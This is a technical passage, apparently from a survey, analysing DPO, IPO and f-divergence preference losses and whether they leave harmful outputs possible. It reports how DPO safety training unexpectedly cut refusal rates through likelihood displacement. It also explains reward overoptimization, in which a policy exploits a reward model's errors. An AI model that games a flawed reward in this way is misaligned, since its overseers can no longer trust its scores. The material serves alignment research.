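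$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma(\beta h), \qquad h = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

Here $h$ measures how far training has widened the log-ratio between the two answers. It starts at 0, where the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Because $Z$ cancels, DPO avoids a sum over every possible output. The cancellation also removes the only term that involved outputs outside the pair.

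Take the running example with just one safe answer and one harmful answer, which have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 under the reference model. If a share $s$ of raters prefer the safe answer, the average loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta h) = s$, and the harmful probability $q$ satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

| Raters who prefer the safe answer | Implied reward gap | $q$ at $\beta = 1$ | $q$ at $\beta = 0.1$ |
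|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 0.0037 | $4.6 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.0011 | $2.9 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| 99% | 4.6 | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-22}$ |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-32}$ |
| 100% | infinite | 0 | 0 |

The first row reproduces the KL-penalized optimum for a reward gap of 1. In the last row, $\beta$ no longer matters.

### When one answer always wins

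Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) identified this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, a few months after DPO appeared. They considered the case where raters always prefer $y$ to $y'$. The Bradley-Terry model can fit this only if $r(y) - r(y')$ is infinite, and the closed form then gives $y'$ zero probability at any penalty weight. The theorem that every output stays possible under a KL penalty assumes finite rewards, so it doesn't apply here.

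Small samples of preferences are often unanimous, even though real preferences rarely are. Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 80% for the better answer. With three independent labels, there is a 51% chance that all three favor it and a 0.8% chance that all three favor the worse answer. In the second case, the optimum gives the better answer zero probability. A single label is always unanimous, and it favors the worse answer 20% of the time.

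Hu and colleagues restate the argument for some public preference datasets, which have two answers and one label for each prompt, so the observed preference is always 100%. The policies that minimize the DPO loss are then independent of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for every positive, finite $\beta$. Although $\beta$ is supposed to trade off reward against closeness to the reference model, it has no effect on the optimum.

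In principle RLHF has the same problem, because the reward model that best fits unanimous labels also puts an infinite gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected answers. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF does better in practice because developers regularize the reward model, so it underfits the labels. The rewards then stay finite, and the KL penalty can still keep the fine-tuned model close to the original. DPO doesn't have this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

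DPO has been tested on a toy problem with three possible answers, each with its own adjustable logit. The data had one comparison for each pair of answers, all consistent with a single ranking. Over 18,000 training steps, DPO converged on the top-ranked answer for every penalty weight tested.

A softmax network never reaches exactly zero, so in practice $\beta$ affects how close the harmful probability is to zero when training stops. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, note that $\beta$ can limit how fast the probability approaches zero but can't change the value it approaches. In the two-answer example with unanimous labels, each gradient step at learning rate $\eta$ increases $h$ by $2\eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. After 1,000 steps at $\eta = 1$, the harmful probability is about $5 \times 10^{-6}$ with $\beta = 1$ and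 $3 \times 10^{-15}$ with $\beta = 0.1$.

Plain policy gradient only reaches $5 \times 10^{-4}$ in the same number of steps. DPO takes its rejected answers from a fixed dataset, so its gradient lacks the factor $\pi(a)$ that slows policy gradient down. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) criticize DPO for this in *Suan* because it gives improbable pairs the same weight as probable ones.

Models trained with DPO still resemble their reference models. Hu and colleagues attribute this to early stopping, weight decay and other limits on training. The derivation of DPO assumes that training can reach any policy, so these limits break its equivalence to RLHF. In a toy experiment, Hu and colleagues added the same extra penalty to DPO and to RLHF with the correct reward. The two methods gave the same result when the penalty was zero, and their results differed more as it grew.

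### IPO replaces the endless push with a target

Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss, identity preference optimization (IPO). Instead of a Bradley-Terry reward, it uses the probability that an answer beats a randomly drawn alternative. This number is between 0 and 1, so unanimous labels can't make it infinite. Written with $\beta$ for the penalty weight, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

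The target $1/(2\beta)$ comes from the size of the reward gap. Suppose there are two answers and the first always beats the second. If comparing an answer with itself counts as a tie, the first answer's chance of beating a random alternative is higher than the second's by exactly $1/2$. The KL optimum divides this gap by $\beta$.

Training moves $h$ towards the target and pulls it back if it overshoots, whereas DPO's gradient always widens the gap. In the two-answer example at $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5, which leaves the harmful answer with a probability of $6.8 \times 10^{-5}$, about 1/150 of its probability under the reference model. Raising $\beta$ brings the optimum closer to the reference model, as a penalty weight should.

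So IPO restores the behavior of the KL penalty, which keeps every output possible, but it doesn't fix every problem with DPO. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that both losses depend on the policy only through $h$, which is zero at the reference model. For almost any dataset, training can lower either loss by moving $h$ away from zero, so both losses push the policy away from the reference model even where that model was already ideal.

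### Why a zero for the rejected answer isn't a zero for harm

DPO's optimum can assign exactly zero probability to rejected answers in the dataset, but the set of harmful answers is vastly larger. Reducing a million texts to zero, each as improbable as the earlier 200-token example (about $6 \times 10^{-61}$), would remove less than $10^{-54}$ from the total probability of harmful answers. If DPO makes a model safer, it does so because changes to the shared weights also affect harmful answers that weren't in the data.

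The loss doesn't control those other answers. Suppose that the chosen answer is a refusal, that the rejected answer is harmful, and that the model can also give other safe and harmful answers which never appear in the data:

| Output | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen refusal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Rejected harmful answer | 0.005 | $5 \times 10^{-8}$ | $5 \times 10^{-9}$ |
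| Other safe answers | 0.49 | 0.495 | 0.05 |
| Other harmful answers | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.9 |

Both policies make the refusal ten million times as likely as the rejected answer, so they have the same DPO loss, 0.27 at $\beta = 0.1$. Yet policy A gives a harmful answer 0.5% of the time and policy B 90% of the time. IPO also gives them equal losses. Azar and colleagues include a similar case in their appendix, where the data cover only two of three possible answers. The optimum fixes the ratio between those two and leaves the third answer's probability undetermined.

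Fisch and colleagues prove a general result for DPO, assuming that each answer has its own free parameter and appears in only one pair. A policy is then optimal if it gives every rejected answer zero probability and every chosen answer some positive probability, however small. So almost all the probability can go to answers that never appear in the data.

DPO's loss ignores most outputs, although its derivation starts from a KL penalty over all of them. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same loss follows from a weaker objective, whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as every answer in it, the weaker objective's optimum reduces each answer in the dataset, including the chosen one, to at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference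 probability. This happens because the penalty's generator, $u \ln u$, is lowest at $u = 1/e$, where $u$ is the ratio of an answer's probability to its reference probability. Lowering this ratio from 1 to 0.37 for an answer in the dataset reduces the penalty, and the answers that gain the probability are not penalized.

Other recent papers give similar diagnoses. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes the problem as underspecified and adds constraints to stop the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers from collapsing. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) traces the problem to a simplified regularizer. Restoring the full regularizer would fix the problem but requires summing over an enormous number of answers, so the method uses an approximation. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the problem to DPO's implied reward not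 being normalized.

### When preferred answers become less likely too

Researchers had noticed by 2024 that DPO often lowers the probability of chosen answers along with rejected ones. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The probability that chosen answers lose must go to other answers. This is harmless if those answers are paraphrases of the chosen one, and dangerous if they mean the opposite.

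Their experiments are now history, since they used small models from that period, but they remain the clearest demonstration. In the simplest one, they trained a model with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, and each answer was one token. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Trained to prefer | Preferred token's probability | Other tokens that gained |
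|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The proposed explanation concerns the vectors the network uses to compute its logits. Training on a pair moves the text's vector along the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' stored vectors. If the two tokens have similar meanings, most of what their vectors share cancels out, and moving in the remaining direction may raise a third token's logit more than either of theirs.

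A made-up example in two dimensions shows how this can happen. The stored vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1, −1) for "Never" and (−1, 1) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 1). Moving along it leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" and raises that of "Yes". If the three tokens start with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, three units of movement change these to about 0.47, 0.001 and 0.53. Training has widened the gap between "No" and "Never" as intended, but it has also made "Yes" the most likely answer.

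Razin and colleagues then tested whether this could undo safety training. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, each generate two answers to each unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench, a test set for refusals. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals ranked higher, and a reward model broke ties. They trained each model with DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

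The training was meant only to increase refusals, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on the test prompts were similar. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the training pushed one refusal down relative to another. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals caused the same problem.

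Razin and colleagues prevented the drop in refusal rates by changing the training data. They scored each pair by how similar its two answers were in the model's internal vectors, and refusal rates rose when they trained on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers. Adding a loss term that directly raises the chosen answer's probability also prevented the drop, but it increased refusals less. Displacement also appeared when they repeated the single-prompt tests with IPO. This is expected, because IPO limits the gap between two answers but not how far both can fall.

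### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later studies disagree about where the lost probability goes. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that it can flow to answers that were already likely before DPO training, whether or not raters would prefer them. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports a shift towards answers unlike those in the data. Where the probability goes probably depends on the model and the dataset, and the loss does not steer it to safe answers. *C2-DPO* reports that the best results usually come from raising the probability of some unseen answers.

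To measure how persistent the decline is, Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs, or passes through the data, on about 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Of the chosen summaries that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three. The model's own summaries also got worse as judged by GPT-4, which preferred them to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one epoch and 34.7% after four.

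That figure of 99.63% isn't typical of DPO. When the same researchers trained Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, only 35.57% of the chosen answers that fell in probability in the first epoch kept falling in all of the next three. Neither dataset was about safety. The researchers' proposed remedy, SquaredPO, replaces the KL divergence with another divergence and reduces the two figures to 4.21% and 1.64%.

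The 2026 safety results are better than those of Razin and colleagues, but the underlying problem remains. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained models from eight families on a dataset of safety preferences and attacked them with four sets of harmful prompts. DPO was among the best methods at reducing harmful answers, even though the chosen answers became less likely in the model whose training they tracked. It also made models refuse more harmless requests and give worse answers. IPO caused less of this damage but made the models only slightly safer.

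In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) still describe severe overfitting in safety training, and adjust how strongly each answer in a pair affects the model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls displacement a critical issue and links it to pairs with similar answers, as Razin and colleagues do.

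Cherednichenko and Klypa also varied $\beta$ on Llama-3.1. At 0.01, the lowest value, the DPO-trained model's answers were so poor that the rate of successful attacks no longer indicated how safe the model was. Across the range they tried, changing $\beta$ didn't predictably limit how far the model drifted from the reference model.

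## Which divergences keep every output possible

With finite rewards, the KL penalty keeps harmful outputs possible because its slope becomes infinite as an output's probability falls to zero. Any other f-divergence has the same effect if its generator $f$ has a slope of minus infinity at zero. If the slope there is finite, the optimal model can give some outputs zero probability. The usual way of deriving a DPO-type loss works only for divergences whose optimal model gives every output a nonzero probability.

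### The optimality conditions

For a general f-divergence, the best policy for one prompt solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_y \pi(y) = 1,\ \ \pi(y) \ge 0$$

We attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to the sum and a separate multiplier $\mu(y)$ to each condition $\pi(y) \ge 0$. With $u(y)$ for the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the optimum satisfies

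$$r(y) - \beta f'(u(y)) - \lambda + \mu(y) = 0, \qquad \mu(y) \ge 0, \qquad \mu(y)\,\pi(y) = 0$$

wherever the derivative exists. The last condition, complementary slackness, means that $\mu(y)$ can be positive only if $\pi(y)$ is zero. Outputs with positive probability therefore all have the same marginal value, $\lambda$, and inverting $f'$ gives their probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

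For reverse KL, the inverse is an exponential, so $\lambda$ factors out and becomes the normalizing constant $Z$. For other divergences, $\lambda$ stays inside the inverse and usually has to be found by numerical search.

Now suppose that the optimum gives some output zero probability. If $f$ has a finite slope $f'(0)$ there, the first condition becomes $\mu(y) = \lambda - r(y) + \beta f'(0)$. This is nonnegative only if

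$$r(y) \le \lambda + \beta f'(0)$$

An output with a low enough reward meets this condition, so it has zero probability at the optimum. If the slope is minus infinity, so is the right-hand side, and no finite reward is low enough. Every output then has positive probability, so every $\mu(y)$ is zero by complementary slackness.

That argument cuts a corner, because a generator with an infinite slope has no derivative at zero. The proof by Pipano and colleagues avoids the problem by comparing two policies directly. Take a policy that gives output $i$ zero probability and output $j$ a positive one, and move a small amount $\varepsilon$ from $j$ to $i$. For small $\varepsilon$, the objective changes per unit moved by approximately

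$$r(i) - r(j) + \beta f'(u(j)) - \beta\,\frac{f(t) - f(0)}{t}, \qquad t = \frac{\varepsilon}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)}$$

The first three terms are finite. The fraction tends to the slope at zero, so if that slope is minus infinity, the last term grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. A small enough move then improves the objective, so the policy with the zero was not optimal. When $f(0)$ is itself infinite, as for forward KL, the proof is shorter because a policy with a zero has an infinite penalty.

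A limit on average harm doesn't change this result. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) maximize one reward under a KL penalty and require a minimum expected value for a second reward, which could be a safety score. If some policy exceeds that minimum, the optimum has the usual exponential form with the combined reward $r_1 + \kappa r_2$, where $\kappa$ is finite. The combined reward is also finite, so every output stays possible. They point out that their guarantee covers the average, not each response.

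### Slope at zero and growth at infinity

The table lists the common generators, most in the form that *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses. Growth at infinity is the limit of $f(u)/u$ as $u$ goes to infinity.

| Divergence | Generator $f(u)$ | Slope at zero | Growth at infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $u \ln u$ | $-\infty$ | $\infty$ |
| Forward KL | $-\ln u$ | $-\infty$ | 0 |
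| Jensen-Shannon | $u \ln u - (u+1)\ln\frac{u+1}{2}$ | $-\infty$ | $\ln 2$ |
| α-divergence, $0 < \alpha < 1$ | $\frac{u^{1-\alpha} - (1-\alpha)u - \alpha}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}$ | $-\infty$ | $1/\alpha$ |
| Chi-squared | $(u-1)^2$ | $-2$ | $\infty$ |
| Total variation | $\frac{1}{2}\lvert u-1\rvert$ | $-\frac{1}{2}$ | $\frac{1}{2}$ |
| Chi-squared plus KL | $\frac{1}{2}(u-1)^2 + u \ln u$ | $-\infty$ | $\infty$ |

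Only chi-squared and total variation have a finite slope at zero, so only they can give an output exactly zero probability. The optimum does this only when the reward gap is large enough relative to $\beta$.

The finite numbers in the table, unlike the infinite ones, depend partly on how one writes the generator. Adding $c(u-1)$ to $f$ raises both the slope and the growth by $c$ but leaves the divergence unchanged, because $u - 1$ averages to zero under the reference model. For example, $-\ln u$ and $u - 1 - \ln u$ both give forward KL, but their growth is 0 and 1 respectively.

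The growth rate of $f$ as $u$ goes to infinity determines whether the policy can add outputs that the reference model can't produce. The ratio $u$ is undefined for these outputs, so the general definition of an f-divergence sets their penalty to the growth rate times their total probability. If the rate is infinite, a policy with a finite penalty can't produce them, but if it is finite, a high enough reward can give such an output positive probability.

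A softmax reference model gives every output positive probability, but adding a filter sets some outputs to zero. Reverse KL keeps filtered outputs at zero for any finite reward, while forward KL can bring them back if their reward is high enough. In the running example with $\beta = 0.1$, forward KL has $\lambda \approx 1.10$, and a filtered output returns if its reward is higher than that. If a faulty reward model scores the output at 1.2, the optimum gives it about half of the probability.

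### How much harm each divergence leaves

The running example has safe outputs with probability 0.99 and reward 1 and harmful outputs with probability 0.01 and reward 0. Let $u_s$ and $u_h$ be their ratios at the optimum. Subtracting the optimality condition for harmful outputs from the one for safe outputs removes $\lambda$:

$$f'(u_s) - f'(u_h) = \frac{\Delta}{\beta}, \qquad 0.99\,u_s + 0.01\,u_h = 1$$

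With forward KL and $\beta = 0.1$, the first equation becomes $1/u_h - 1/u_s = 10$. Since $u_s$ is close to 1, $u_h$ is about 0.091, and the harmful probability is $9.1 \times 10^{-4}$. The same calculation gives the other entries:

| Divergence | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.0023 | $2.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{-46}$ |
| Reverse KL | 0.0037 | $4.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{-46}$ |
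| Chi-squared plus KL | 0.0057 | $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-45}$ |
| α-divergence, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.0045 | $2.8 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Forward KL | 0.0050 | $9.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | $9.9 \times 10^{-5}$ |

All five divergences have a slope of minus infinity at zero, but at $\beta = 0.01$ the harmful probabilities they leave differ by more than forty orders of magnitude because $f'$ falls at different rates as $u$ approaches zero. For the first three, it falls like $\ln u$, so the harmful probability shrinks exponentially in $1/\beta$. For forward KL, it falls like $-1/u$, so the harmful probability is roughly proportional to $\beta$. The α-divergence with $\alpha = 0.5$ lies in between, and its harmful probability is roughly proportional to $\beta^2$ when $\beta$ is small.

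At $\beta = 0.1$, a service that answered a billion such prompts a day would give about 910,000 harmful answers under forward KL and 460 under reverse KL. But the same $\beta$ doesn't mean the same strength of regularization, and a developer could match reverse KL by lowering the forward KL weight to about $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$, a factor of some 2,200. The scale of the generator also matters. The Jensen-Shannon generator in the table is twice the usual one, which would leave a harmful probability of only $1.0 \times 10^{-11}$ at $\beta = 0.1$.

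### f-DPO: the same recipe with other divergences

Wang and colleagues asked whether other divergences could take the place of KL in DPO. Solving the optimality condition for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right) + \lambda - \mu(y)$$

When we substitute this into the Bradley-Terry model, $\lambda$ cancels, as $\beta \ln Z$ did for DPO. But $\mu(y)$ differs between answers, so it doesn't cancel, and the policy doesn't determine it. If a reward of −1 already gives an answer zero probability, lowering the reward to −100 leaves the policy unchanged, although the two rewards imply very different preferences.

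The recipe therefore needs every $\mu(y)$ to be zero. Wang and colleagues guarantee this by requiring that $f'$ be invertible and that zero lie outside its domain. The result is the f-DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{f\text{-DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}\right) - \beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right)$$

Reverse KL qualifies and gives back the DPO loss. Forward KL, Jensen-Shannon and the α-divergences between forward and reverse KL also qualify. Chi-squared and total variation don't, because their derivatives stay finite at zero. Total variation also fails because its derivative takes only two values and so has no inverse.

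Wang and colleagues trained a small open model, Pythia 2.8B, on Anthropic HH, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The table lists their results next to the harmful probability that each divergence leaves in the running example at $\beta = 0.1$. Higher entropy means more varied answers.

| Divergence | Harmful probability in the running example | Accuracy on HH | Entropy |
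|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $4.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 67.2% | 12.25 |
| Jensen-Shannon | $2.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 66.8% | 12.31 |
| α = 0.3 | $9.9 \times 10^{-5}$ | 59.8% | 12.85 |
| α = 0.5 | $2.8 \times 10^{-4}$ | 61.7% | 12.90 |
| α = 0.7 | $5.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 57.4% | 12.98 |
| Forward KL | $9.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 54.3% | 13.01 |

The two divergences whose derivatives fall logarithmically gave the highest accuracy and the least variety. This fits the theory, since the others protect unlikely answers more strongly, but it is weak evidence about safety because none of the experiments measured how often a model gave harmful answers. Accuracy also wasn't a reliable guide to quality. On a set of open-ended questions, GPT-4 judged the Jensen-Shannon model's answers better than the reverse KL model's.

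The choice of divergence also affects how stable training is. When Wang and colleagues added forward KL or Jensen-Shannon penalties to the PPO reward, training became unstable because the penalties varied widely between samples. If an answer has a thousandth of its probability under the reference model, the penalty on a single sample is −6.9 under reverse KL, 686 under Jensen-Shannon and 6,908 under forward KL. The large values come from the same steepness near zero that keeps rare outputs possible.

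Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, object that f-DPO has a different optimal policy from DPO and sacrifices answer quality for diversity. They change the loss but keep DPO's optimal policy, so their method doesn't alter which outputs are possible. They report gains over DPO in both quality and diversity.

### A usable loss means no zeros

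Wang and colleagues showed that their condition is sufficient for a DPO-type loss. Pipano and colleagues found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. They call a generator $f$ "DPO-inducing" if substituting any optimal policy into the Bradley-Terry model yields the f-DPO loss. Suppose that $f$ is continuous, and that $f'(u)$ is continuous for $u > 0$ and has a limit, finite or infinite, as $u$ falls to zero. Then $f$ is DPO-inducing exactly when that limit is minus infinity. The theorem doesn't require $f$ to be convex.

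The proof shows that a divergence is DPO-inducing exactly when no optimal policy gives any output zero probability, whatever the rewards, the reference model and the positive penalty weight. The argument above, that moving a little probability to a deleted output always helps, proves one direction. For the other, Pipano and colleagues construct a case where a generator with bounded slope produces a zero. The reference model spreads its probability evenly over $n$ outputs, one of which has a very high reward while the rest have reward 0. If the high reward is large enough, the optimal policy gives that output all the probability. The policy then no longer determines the reward gaps, so the substitution fails.

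The divergences that fit the DPO recipe are exactly those whose optimum can't reduce any output's probability to zero, so a regularizer that can delete harmful outputs has to come from outside this family. Later theory has kept the same restriction. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove performance bounds for training that collects new preferences as it goes. They adopt Wang's condition throughout, which again excludes chi-squared and total variation.

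This assumes finite rewards, but unanimous labels imply infinite ones. The f-DPO loss then has the same defect as DPO. As the rejected answer's probability falls to zero, its $f'$ goes to minus infinity and the loss keeps falling, so training can push the probability towards zero without limit. The same infinite slope keeps an output's probability above zero when raters sometimes disagree.

### Why χPO adds KL to chi-squared

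The argument for chi-squared concerns overoptimization rather than deletion. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those in its training data, so a policy that moves towards other answers can get high reward scores while the real quality of its answers falls. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL is too weak to prevent this and that chi-squared measures the danger better.

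The reason is a short calculation. Let $\hat r$ be the learned reward and $r^*$ the true one. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in a policy's expected reward satisfies

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r - r^*]\bigr| = \bigl|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[u\,(\hat r - r^*)]\bigr| \le \sqrt{C^{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(\hat r - r^*)^2]}, \qquad C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[u^2]$$

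The second square root is the reward model's typical error on data from the reference model, and more data can reduce it. The first is how much a policy can magnify that error. With the generator $\frac{1}{2}(u-1)^2$, $C^{\pi}$ equals $1 + 2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so a chi-squared penalty directly limits the magnification.

Consider a worthless answer with a reference probability of 0.00001 that the reward model wrongly scores at 1, while every other answer correctly scores 0. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum gives the worthless answer these probabilities:

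| Divergence | Probability of the overscored answer |
|---|---|
| Chi-squared plus KL | 0.0088% |
| Reverse KL | 18% |
| Forward KL | 90% |
| α-divergence, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 96% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 99.995% |

Growth at infinity matters most here. It is infinite for the first two divergences and finite for the other three, which therefore only weakly penalize making a rare answer thousands of times more likely. Moving to the reverse KL optimum gives a KL divergence of only 1.6 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 1,630. Jensen-Shannon left the least harm in the running example but does worst here, so no single number ranks these regularizers by safety.

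Chi-squared alone doesn't work with DPO's derivation because its optimum can give some outputs zero probability. Huang and colleagues therefore add KL, which gives the generator $\frac{1}{2}(u-1)^2 + u \ln u$ with derivative $u + \ln u$. Near zero, the logarithm dominates and keeps every output possible. At high ratios, the linear term dominates and limits the probability of overscored answers. The resulting method, χPO, differs from DPO mainly in replacing $\ln u$ with $u + \ln u$ in the loss. It also clips the difference between the two answers' terms to a fixed range.

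If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the ratio $u$ at χPO's optimum is at most about $1 + R/\beta$, up to a constant factor. Under reverse KL, it can reach about $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these limits are about 11 and 22,000. The lower limit on $u$ is about $e^{-R/\beta}$ for both regularizers.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\beta$, χPO's shortfall in true reward against any comparison policy $\pi^\star$ is at most of the order

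$$V e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^\star} \ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $n$ is the number of preference pairs, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from, and $V$ limits the reward gaps those policies imply. What matters is that only $C^{\pi^\star}$ appears. χPO competes with any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover others badly. Comparable results for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the whole class. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a class that contains the ideal regularized policy. The best $\beta$ also depends on $C^{\pi^\star}$, which developers don't know in advance, and a choice made without it gives a somewhat weaker bound.

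This guarantee concerns average reward, so a policy can satisfy it and still produce harmful outputs. Huang and colleagues note that the lower limit on $u$, which comes from the KL term, matters to their analysis only in deriving the loss. Developers who train a separate reward model can drop the KL term and keep strong guarantees. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses chi-squared alone, and its policy gives low-scoring answers exactly zero probability.

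In experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, χPO's advantage over DPO was largest when regularization was weak and training was long. With $\beta = 0.05$ and one epoch, χPO's win rate was 56.5% and DPO's was 55.8%, a difference within the margin of error. With $\beta = 0.005$ and four epochs, χPO's win rate was 51.6% and DPO's was 0.5%.

Two papers qualify the claim that KL is too weak. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) reports that good coverage of the optimal policy alone is necessary and sufficient for learning from fixed data under a KL penalty. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) describes one way to learn with only this coverage, by lowering each estimated reward by a margin for its uncertainty. The weakness therefore comes from combining KL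 with an uncorrected reward estimate. These results measure success by the KL-regularized objective rather than reward alone, so they don't directly contradict Huang and colleagues. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) still finds chi-squared strictly better in the worst case, though the difference is small if the policy can't move far from the reference model.

### SquaredPO: a steeper, nonconvex generator

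Pipano and colleagues' theorem allows nonconvex generators, and they tried one, $f(u) = \frac{1}{2}(\ln u)^2$. Its derivative is $(\ln u)/u$, which goes to minus infinity at zero even faster than forward KL's. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, looks like DPO's with a separate penalty weight $\beta/u$ for each answer. When an answer has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability, its weight is ten times what it was at the reference probability. A rejected answer therefore doesn't have to shrink far before the loss becomes small.

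The steepness also leaves more probability on harmful outputs at the optimum. In the running example with one safe and one harmful answer, SquaredPO's generator gives the harmful answer a probability of about 0.0017, nearly twice what forward KL gives it.

The design was meant to reduce likelihood displacement, the fall in the chosen answers' probability under DPO. Pipano and colleagues argue that a generator resists displacement only if its minimum is at $u = 1$ or higher. The minimum is at 0.37 for DPO's generator, 0.57 for χPO's and 1 for SquaredPO's. But this test depends on how the generator is written. Replacing $u \ln u$ with $u \ln u - (u - 1)$ moves the minimum to 1 without changing the divergence or the DPO loss. The larger weight on answers that have become unlikely is a better explanation, because it is a property of the loss itself.

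Pipano and colleagues also ran their experiment on Reddit summaries with SquaredPO and χPO, using the same $\beta$ of 0.01 as for DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's summaries to the original model's:

| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

After four epochs, SquaredPO's lead over DPO is far larger than the uncertainty of about one point in each figure, and its lead over χPO is about twice the combined uncertainty. The comparison used standard DPO settings, without tuning them for SquaredPO. Still, GPT-4 barely preferred the trained model to the starting model, with a win rate of 51%. SquaredPO prevented the decline seen with DPO, but no method improved the summaries much in this experiment.

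## Chi-squared, total variation and Tsallis regularizers: optima with exact zeros

Regularizers with a finite slope at zero can give an output exactly zero probability if its reward is low enough. The threshold depends on the divergence and the penalty weight and, under chi-squared, also on how often the reference model produces harmful outputs. For the network itself to produce an exact zero, it also needs an output layer other than softmax.

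### The chi-squared threshold

The generator $f(u) = \frac{1}{2}(u-1)^2$ is half the chi-squared generator in the earlier table, and its derivative is $u - 1$. Putting this into the optimality conditions gives

$$u(y) = \max\left(0,\ 1 + \frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

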